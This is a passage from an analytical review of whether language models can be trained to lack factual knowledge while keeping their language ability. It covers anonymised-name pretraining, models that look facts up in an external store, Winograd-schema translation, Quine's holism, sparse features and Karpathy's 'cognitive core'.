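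As a control, Cohen and colleagues trained a model on text in which random names of the same type replaced the real ones, so a sentence about Napoleon's birthplace might give the wrong man and the wrong town. This should also prevent a model from learning true facts. With passages retrieved from Wikipedia, this model scored 38.1 on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, compared with 35.7 for the ordinary model and 44.9 for the anonymised one. If a lack of facts were enough to improve how well a model reads the passages, random names should have helped more. But they may also have made the training documents harder to follow, so the comparison is inconclusive.

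### Questions that no model could answer

The closed-book scores have a more serious problem because, according to the paper's description of its method, the program anonymises questions as well as passages. "The capital of France is" would become "The capital of GPE131 is", which even a model that knew every capital could not complete. If the model wrote another placeholder, the program could still restore only names that had appeared in its input, and "Paris" had not. The ordinary model received the real question. A score of 3.7% could therefore result from the form of the question, regardless of what facts the weights contain.

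Asking the anonymised model questions with real names would show which explanation is right. Cohen and colleagues list a closed-book score of 2.9% for this condition, in a smaller training run. If correct, this score is strong evidence that the model lacks the facts. But it is identical to the score with anonymised questions, and they describe this experiment only for questions that come with context, so they may have copied the number from there.

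Two other results are just as hard to interpret. In one, the researchers continued training an ordinary model on anonymised text, and its closed-book score fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. No model could score 28.5% on questions about placeholders like GPE131, so at least some of the closed-book tests must have used real names. The result also suggests that anonymised text does little to remove facts a model has already learned.

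In the other experiment, the program replaced only some of the names in the training text.

| Share of recognised names replaced | Closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.1% |
| 50% | 20.9% |
| 75% | 9.0% |
| All | 2.9% |

The models may have learned fewer facts as the share of replaced names rose, but replacing names in the questions could also explain the scores. If each question contained one name and the program replaced the same share of those names, a model that knew everything the ordinary one did would score about 17%, 9% and 0%, which is close to the actual results.

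The way the model was trained is better evidence that it never learned the facts than its scores are. A model can hardly learn that Paris is the capital of France from text that seldom contains either name. The researchers checked 50 documents by hand and estimate that the program misses about 13% of names. If the misses were independent, both names would remain in about 1.7% of the sentences that state the fact. A fact stated 10,000 times in the original text would still appear about 170 times, although the program is more likely to miss rare names than famous ones like Paris.

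The anonymised model had less knowledge of named entities than the ordinary model, but still had some. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify a named entity from a model's hidden states. The classifiers were right 78.4% of the time for the ordinary model and 52.1% for the anonymised one. The paper doesn't report how accurate guessing would be, so it is hard to say how much knowledge the 52.1% represents.

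A fairer test would give both models the same multiple-choice questions with real names, after briefly training them on other facts so that they can handle names. If the anonymised model never learned the capitals, teaching it twenty of them should not bring back the rest. Most unlearning methods have failed this test, because retraining the model on some of the removed facts brought back others.

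### Knowledge without names

Even if the program replaced every name, a good deal of world knowledge would remain in the text. The program leaves numbers, dates and common nouns alone, so the model can still learn that whales are mammals, water freezes at 0°C and antibiotics don't cure colds. It can also learn from descriptions, because a sentence that identifies a president only as the 44th leader of the world's most powerful country contains no name to replace. Pronouns stay too, so the model can learn which jobs the text associates with men or women.

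Common-sense scores rose on all three tests at every model size, which confirms that this knowledge survives. The method therefore removes, at most, knowledge tied to names. It could not make a model forget medicine, because most of medicine is about diseases, organs and drugs in general.

The program also replaces words it should keep. One of the researchers' examples is a question about whether a microwave would heat a brick faster than a glass of water. The program treated "microwave" as a product name and replaced it with "PRODUCT195". The anonymised model correctly answered no, but it could not have reasoned about microwaves. A few right answers of this kind are weak evidence of common sense.

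### How well the anonymised model writes

Cohen and colleagues tested language ability with SuperGLUE, a set of text-comprehension tasks. They report results only for a model with the Llama-3.2 1B architecture.

| Exercise | Ordinary model | Anonymised training |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 62.8% | 66.5% |
| Choosing a cause or effect (COPA) | 55.7% | 59.0% |
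| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 61.4% | 63.7% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 70.6% | 70.5% |
| Telling apart the meanings of a word (WiC) | 61.2% | 58.8% |
| Average of all seven exercises | 64.4% | 65.8% |

The average hardly changed. The largest loss was on WiC, the task most directly about word meanings, but a 2.4-point difference between just two models may be due to chance. None of the tasks tests grammar on its own. The researchers did not use minimal pairs, which would suit this model well because many contain no names.

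The study also reports no test of free writing. The models gave short answers or chose between labels, and the paper includes no paragraph written by the anonymised model. That model would presumably write sentences such as "PERSON12 moved to GPE40 in 1962". These could be grammatical, but the model would have no names to replace the placeholders.

The training records can't replace a test of the models' writing. With 10 billion tokens, the anonymised model's average penalty on unseen text was 2.26 nats per token, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary model. Most of this difference could be unrelated to grammar. If the program picks each new name's label at random from 100 possibilities, even a perfect model incurs a penalty of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, every time someone new appears. The two models were also tested on different texts.

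### Looking facts up instead of learning them

A model that looks facts up can keep real names in its writing. Earlier systems trained models together with a searchable collection of text. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) traces this work from REALM, one of the first, through RETRO, which used a large collection to match bigger models, to Atlas. These systems gave the model text to consult but did not prevent it from memorising facts as well.

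Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to prevent this. (The group now calls these models limited memory language models.) They used an annotating model to find facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and store them in a database of 54.6 million entries. Each entry has an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and August 15, 1769. The annotating model also inserted a database lookup before each fact in the text. After "Napoleon was born on", the training text contains a query for Napoleon's birth date, then the value from the database, and then the date from the original sentence.

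The training penalty is the usual one, except that it leaves out the value that comes back from the database:

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ), summed over every token xₜ outside the returned values

When the model reaches the date in the original sentence, the lookup has already put that date in its context, so the model only needs to copy it. Training therefore does little to store the date in the weights. The model still has to learn when to look something up and what query to use.

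In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the method more flexible. Their annotating models mark any short stretch of text that states a fact, whether or not it fits the three-part format. The language model produces a special token instead of writing out a query, and a search program uses the hidden state at that token to find the closest of about 240 million entries. They also trained the language model on 90 billion tokens of general web text.

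This model, with 360 million parameters, answered 21.7% of the questions in SimpleQA, a deliberately difficult set, which is more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores from memory. Most of its mistakes come from the search. In a sample of 100 questions from PopQA, which asks about obscure people and works, it made 45 errors. It found the wrong entry in 32 of them, failed to search for the answer in 12, and had the right fact but didn't use it in one.

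### What remains when the store is off

Disconnecting the store shows what the model itself has learned. The table compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, trained on the same text. FactScore is the share of statements in a generated biography that a checking program could confirm.

| Test | Ordinary model | Store on | Store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (completing facts), Zhao and colleagues | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
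| FactScore, Zhao and colleagues | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| T-REx, Feldman and colleagues | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore, Feldman and colleagues | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |
| TriviaQA, Feldman and colleagues | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA, Feldman and colleagues | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |

Comparing the last column, where the store is switched off, with the ordinary model shows how much knowledge the training kept out of the weights. On TriviaQA, the model without its store scores half as much as the ordinary one. On T-REx it keeps 74% of the ordinary score in the first study and 66% in the second, and on the other tests it loses little or nothing. Both groups emphasise how far the scores fall when they switch the store off, but most of that fall only shows that the store was useful.

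Some of the remaining accuracy comes from guessing. Many PopQA questions ask for an occupation, a genre or a country, and an ordinary model with 135 million parameters gets 15.2% of them right, although it can answer only 6.4% of TriviaQA. A vague biography can also earn a decent FactScore because it contains few false claims. TriviaQA is harder to guess, so the drop in its score from 18.6 to 9.2 is probably the best estimate of what the method achieves. That drop could still overstate the effect, because a model that has always looked facts up may do badly when it can't, even if its weights contain the answer.

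Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge stays in the model. They intended to leave general facts, such as that Napoleon had a mother and was born somewhere. The real names also remain throughout the text, so the model can learn that Paris and France are associated without ever having to predict a capital unaided. Feldman and colleagues found that their annotating models missed only 19 of 723 facts in a sample of articles, but that some of the questions they wrote for training revealed facts.

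This limits the method's main attraction, that anyone can delete a fact by deleting its entry. Both groups tested deletion on invented authors. After they removed the entries, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers about those authors from those of a model that had never had the information. The models also kept their other abilities, unlike models that had gone through unlearning. But the invented authors appeared nowhere in Wikipedia. Deleting the entry for the capital of France would not necessarily stop a model from writing "Paris".

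*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) put the store inside the model, as a large table of learned vectors that the model looks up as it processes text. When the researchers switched the table off, the model kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. This is a clearer separation than any pruning experiment achieved without retraining. However, the researchers warn that the model had never run without its table, and a large share of the facts is evidently stored elsewhere.

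### Language in models with a store

A store does not seem to make a model worse at understanding language. On five tests, mostly of common sense, Feldman and colleagues' model trained on web text averaged 55.1, and its ordinary counterpart averaged 55.0. When the models were trained only on Wikipedia, the averages were 40.6 and 41.8. The first study's averages were 37.8 and 37.7, but guessing gives 30.7, so those models were too weak for the comparison to mean much.

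Feldman and colleagues also report that the model had lower perplexity than an ordinary model on articles from Simple English Wikipedia, 10.5 compared with 14.0. The model had looked up the facts in each article, which makes the following words easier to predict, so the lower perplexity is not evidence of better grammar.

These studies do include free writing, in the form of short biographies. When Zhao and colleagues asked for a biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, their ordinary model with 382 million parameters described an album by a pop singer. The model with a database wrote several paragraphs about a footballer. Its sentences are mostly well formed, although it invented a childhood interest in baseball and mixed up several matches. But the researchers graded only the facts and printed no biographies written with the database off.

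A sample from the later model contains a small grammatical error caused by the method. Asked about a film called *The Photo*, the model wrote that *The Photo* "was a American photographic magazine", because it had already written "a" when it looked up what came next.

### Knowing what to look up

Some developers prefer to keep facts in the weights. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter model, treats factual knowledge as a core ability even though the finished system can search. The report argues that a model needs to know something about a subject to write good search queries, and it reserves search for rare and recent facts. For example, someone who has never heard of insulin resistance would struggle to search for its treatment from a patient's symptoms. On short factual questions, however, a smaller model with search did much better than a larger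 one without it.

The anonymised models offer some evidence against this objection. When Cohen and colleagues let their models decide whether to search, the anonymised one searched on 56% of the Natural Questions and scored 44.9, while the ordinary one searched on 41% and scored 38.2. But the objection is about questions where the model has to supply the search term itself, and a question about a named person already contains the best term.

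In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) compromised by inserting web searches and their results into up to 65 billion tokens of ordinary training text and leaving only the results out of the penalty. Their models still have to memorise a good deal, because a search result won't always contain the next fact in a document. With search available, a model with 1.4 billion parameters matched or beat an ordinary one with 3.3 billion on questions that require knowledge. The models were also more willing than ordinary ones to follow a passage that contradicted well-known facts, even though they had learned many of those facts.

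## Sentences that cannot be worded correctly without facts

A model that looks facts up still has to understand what it finds, and sometimes it can't choose the right word without a fact that nobody would think to look up. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," readers know at once that "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. Such a pair of sentences is called a Winograd schema. *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (Davis, 2016) proposes using these pairs to test translation programs, because in many languages the word for "it" can depend on which noun it refers to.

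Some French sentences cannot be worded correctly without facts. Every French noun has a gender, and *FairTranslate* (2025) explains that this gender determines the form of the adjectives and pronouns that go with the noun. For example, "trophée" is masculine and "valise" is feminine.

| English | French |
|---|---|
| The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big | Le trophée ne rentre pas dans la valise parce qu'il est trop grand |
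| The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small | Le trophée ne rentre pas dans la valise parce qu'elle est trop petite |

The genders of the two nouns are facts about French. But to choose between "il" and "elle" without guessing, a translator also has to know that a small object fits in a large container and not the other way round.

A wrong guess is still grammatical, however. "Parce qu'elle est trop grande" is correct French, but it means that the suitcase is too big. "Parce qu'elle est trop grand" is ungrammatical because the adjective doesn't match the pronoun. A model that had lost its knowledge of containers but kept its grammar should often make the first mistake and rarely the second. A grader who checked only grammar would accept its translation, but a French reader would call it wrong.

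A translator can sometimes avoid deciding what a pronoun refers to. Spanish can drop the pronoun, and "grande" has the same form for both genders, so "porque es demasiado grande" is as ambiguous as the English. But "small" must be "pequeño" for the trophy or "pequeña" for the suitcase. Translating into English can require such choices too. In one of Davis's examples, a man lifts a girl onto "ses épaules" (shoulders) or "son lit superposé" (bunk bed). The French possessive agrees with the thing owned and the English one with the owner, so the translator has to work out that the shoulders are his and the bed is hers.

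Some wrong pronouns are failures of agreement and don't come from a missing fact. In 2016, Davis found that three leading translation programs used the masculine French pronoun "ils" when translating "The girls sang a song and they danced", although the girls were the only people in the sentence. Five years later, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), translation systems still did badly on sentences such as "The gardener used the shovel more than the rake because it was poorly made", where German needs a different pronoun for each tool. By then these systems generally wrote fluent German, so fluency evidently didn't depend on getting these pronouns right.

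### From names to laptops

Other sentences depend on knowledge that is harder to classify as linguistic or factual.

| Sentence | What the writer has to know | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The heroine said that she | A heroine is female | The pronoun is a guess |
| Maria said that she | Maria is usually a woman's name | The pronoun is a guess |
| Roses are a type of flower | What roses are | "Gem" seems as good as "flower" |
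| The teacher bought the laptop | People buy things and laptops don't | "The laptop bought the teacher" seems as good |
| The nanny tutored the boy | Who usually teaches whom | "The boy tutored the nanny" seems as likely |

Hanna and colleagues count "Maria said that she" as syntax. A dictionary would explain that "heroine" refers to a woman, but knowing that Maria is usually a woman requires a fact about how people name their children. A model trained on text with placeholders for names would need a clue elsewhere in the document to choose "she". In French, it would need the same clue to choose between "ami" and "amie" for "friend".

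Choosing between "the" and "some" can depend on knowing that roses are flowers. In "He gave her a dozen roses, and she put the flowers in water", "the" shows that the flowers are the roses he gave her. A writer who didn't know that roses are flowers might write "some flowers", which is grammatical but suggests a second bunch.

The laptop example breaks what linguists call a selectional restriction, a limit on the kinds of subject or object a verb accepts. "Buy" needs a subject that can act, and "drink" needs an object that is liquid. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested whether five models, released between 2018 and 2023, followed such limits, using 1,215 pairs of sentences. Many pairs differed only in who did what to whom. The models almost always gave the possible event a higher likelihood than the impossible one. They were less consistent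 when both events were possible and one was merely unlikely, as with the boy and the nanny.

*Shades of Zero* (2025) found finer distinctions than a two-way split that assigns selectional restrictions to language and likelihood to knowledge. It measured surprisal, the same −log p that serves as the training penalty, for descriptions of several kinds of event. Average surprisal rose from probable to improbable events, then to impossible ones (boiling water in a freezer) and inconceivable ones (boiling water in a Tuesday), and was highest for sentences that broke the rules of syntax. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that vectors in a model's hidden states separate these categories better than its output probabilities do, and that they reflect how people sort the same events.

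The five averages fall in the expected order, which shows that a model does not simply divide sentences into fine and broken. This doesn't prove that the scale is continuous, since there could still be a large jump just before the syntax errors. An engineer who wanted to keep the rule about laptops and delete the facts about nannies would have to choose a cut-off.

### The argument against full separation

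These examples support a general argument:

1. Using a word correctly requires some true beliefs about the things it stands for.
2. Those beliefs are world knowledge.
3. So a model that lost all its world knowledge would also lose some of its language.

(For a model, "beliefs" can simply mean information in its weights.)

The first premise is false if "correctly" means only "grammatically". A model can write "two trults" without any information about what a trult is. Mahowald and colleagues cite tests in which models chose the right verb even after nonsense such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair". The premise is much more plausible if correct use includes choosing a word that suits the situation. Someone who didn't know what suitcases are for could write "the suitcases are", but wouldn't know when to call something a suitcase.

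Someone who thinks knowledge can be separated from language can accept this but reject the second premise. Perhaps the belief that suitcases hold things is part of the meaning of "suitcase", just as being unmarried is part of the meaning of "bachelor". An engineer could then keep the meanings of words and delete other facts. Mahowald and colleagues make roughly this distinction, because the brain's language network responds to the meanings of words, whereas people can use general concepts without language.

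*Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, is the best-known attack on such a line. Philosophers call a sentence analytic if its meaning alone makes it true, and synthetic if its truth also depends on the facts. Quine argued that nobody had explained this difference without going in a circle. For example, we might say that "All bachelors are unmarried men" is analytic because "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms. Then we have to explain what makes them synonyms. Applying to the same people isn't enough, since "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same animals but differ in meaning. We could add that bachelors are *necessarily* unmarried, while creatures with hearts only happen to have kidneys. But Quine replied that this use of "necessarily" makes sense only to someone who already understands "analytic".

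Quine's alternative starts from the sentence "Brutus killed Caesar", which would be false if history had gone differently, and also if "killed" meant "begat". Truth therefore depends on both language and fact, but Quine denied that we can split the truth of any single sentence into a linguistic part and a factual part. We test our beliefs against the evidence as a group, and when an observation conflicts with them, we have some choice about which to give up. If this view, a form of holism, is right, there is no principled way to separate the beliefs about suitcases that are part of the word's meaning from those that are about the world.

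Removing knowledge may still be feasible. Quine allowed that beliefs differ in how much else depends on them. Some observations would lead us to give up little more than the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street, while a change to logic or basic physics would affect beliefs everywhere. An engineer may need only this difference of degree. Deleting the houses on Elm Street should remove almost none of a model's language, and deleting the capital of France should remove little more, but deleting how containers work would affect "fit", "full", "inside" and "too big". The argument also implies only that *some* language would be lost, and most methods in this field don't target the kind of knowledge that language depends on. Anonymised training, for example, left everyday common sense intact.

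Quine was also writing about meaning and evidence, not about how a brain or a network stores what it has learned, so two beliefs could be inseparable in his sense and still depend on different weights. The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that whether analytic truths exist is an empirical question. Language models offer a new way to study it.

### Whether sparse features divide meaning into parts

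Grindrod (2026) considers one such answer in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. This is holism about meaning rather than evidence, the view that a word means what it does because of its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view because they represent words as points in a space where similar meanings lie close together. In Grindrod's version, the meaning of "king" depends on which words are its neighbours, such as "queen" and "prince", and not on its exact position.

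Sparse features suggest a rival view, in which "king" is a sum of parts such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. If each word were a short list of separate parts, an engineer could remove knowledge by keeping the parts that define the word and deleting the rest.

Grindrod argues that the features don't look like ingredients of meaning, and that their adding up to the model's activations is little evidence that they are. If someone printed each English word on its own sheet and cut every sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical and combining them would rebuild the words, but no column would be a piece of meaning. Grindrod also looks at which features a small model uses for "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. Four are noticeably active: one for forms of "grow", one for words ending in "-ing", one for words that lead to "me" or "myself", and one for verbs involving the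 body. Most of the activation comes from the first, which is hardly simpler than the word it is supposed to explain.

A random sample of features from Gemma-2 2B includes ones for salt, roofing materials, air conditioning, and aviation rules and pilots' credentials, which are topics rather than basic concepts. Larger autoencoders tend to have even narrower features, such as one for blue squares instead of separate ones for *blue* and *square*. Some have up to 34 million features, far more than a dictionary has words.

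Grindrod concludes that holism still holds, with features added to words as points in the network of similarities. This requires the features to be countable. There is always another direction between any two, so the network would have infinitely many points unless most directions are meaningless. Grindrod thinks most probably are, since nothing meaningful seems to lie halfway between salt and air conditioning.

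The argument rests on a few samples of features and one hand-picked sentence, and a better method might still find simpler parts. It also doesn't show that deleting a fact must damage the model's use of a word. More relevant to removal is Grindrod's point that a model has no separate representations for meaning. It processes grammar, word meanings and facts through the same vectors, so an engineer would have to separate them. If a word's meaning depends on its neighbours, deleting what a model knows about suitcases could move "suitcase" away from "bag" and change how the model uses both, while deleting who owns a particular suitcase should have little effect on either word.

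### The cognitive core and what it would have to know

The most prominent proposal for a model with little knowledge is mainly about reasoning, not language. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that training on internet text does two unrelated things, filling a model with knowledge and building the internal algorithms that make it intelligent. Karpathy thinks the knowledge may hold models back, because they rely on it too much and struggle with anything unlike what is on the internet. He wants to remove the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving strategies.

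Karpathy guesses that about a billion parameters would be enough. He thinks today's models are larger because most internet text is junk and they use most of their capacity to memorise it. Better models could help filter the text down to the parts that help a model learn to think, and a small model could then learn from a large one. He expects that in 20 years people will be able to have a productive conversation with a model of that size, which will detect when it lacks a fact and look it up.

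In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, a blog post written before the interview, Goedecke doubts that reasoning can be separated from knowledge so easily. People learn a technique from concrete examples and only later apply it generally. The examples may be "load-bearing", so removing them from a model would also remove the technique. Goedecke also suggests that good reasoning may need broad concepts such as "animal" or "pet", which larger models seem to represent better than small ones.

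The evidence so far is mixed. The curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues removed rare facts and left logic intact, as Karpathy would hope. But it also damaged arithmetic, which we would expect if Goedecke's objection is right and the model relies on memorised sums.

Karpathy assumes that the core can hold a conversation, and Goedecke discusses only reasoning, so neither makes a claim about grammar. The objection could also apply to language if models needed particular stored sentences to write new ones. Mahowald and colleagues describe some evidence against this. Models show some sensitivity to a construction like "Surprising though I know it may be", which appeared only 58 times in a collection of 7 billion sentences. In another study, most sequences of five or more words that GPT-2 wrote were not in its training text. Models therefore seem to learn much of their grammar as general patterns,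 which could survive the loss of many individual examples.

However, general patterns of French aren't enough to determine whether the trophy or the suitcase is too big. Karpathy concedes that a core would need a basic curriculum of knowledge, because a model that had to look everything up couldn't think in its head. It would also need some knowledge to understand what it looked up. If it looked up "suitcase" but knew nothing about containers, clothes or travel, it would have to look those up too. The basic curriculum should therefore include how containers work, but the model could look up the capital of France.
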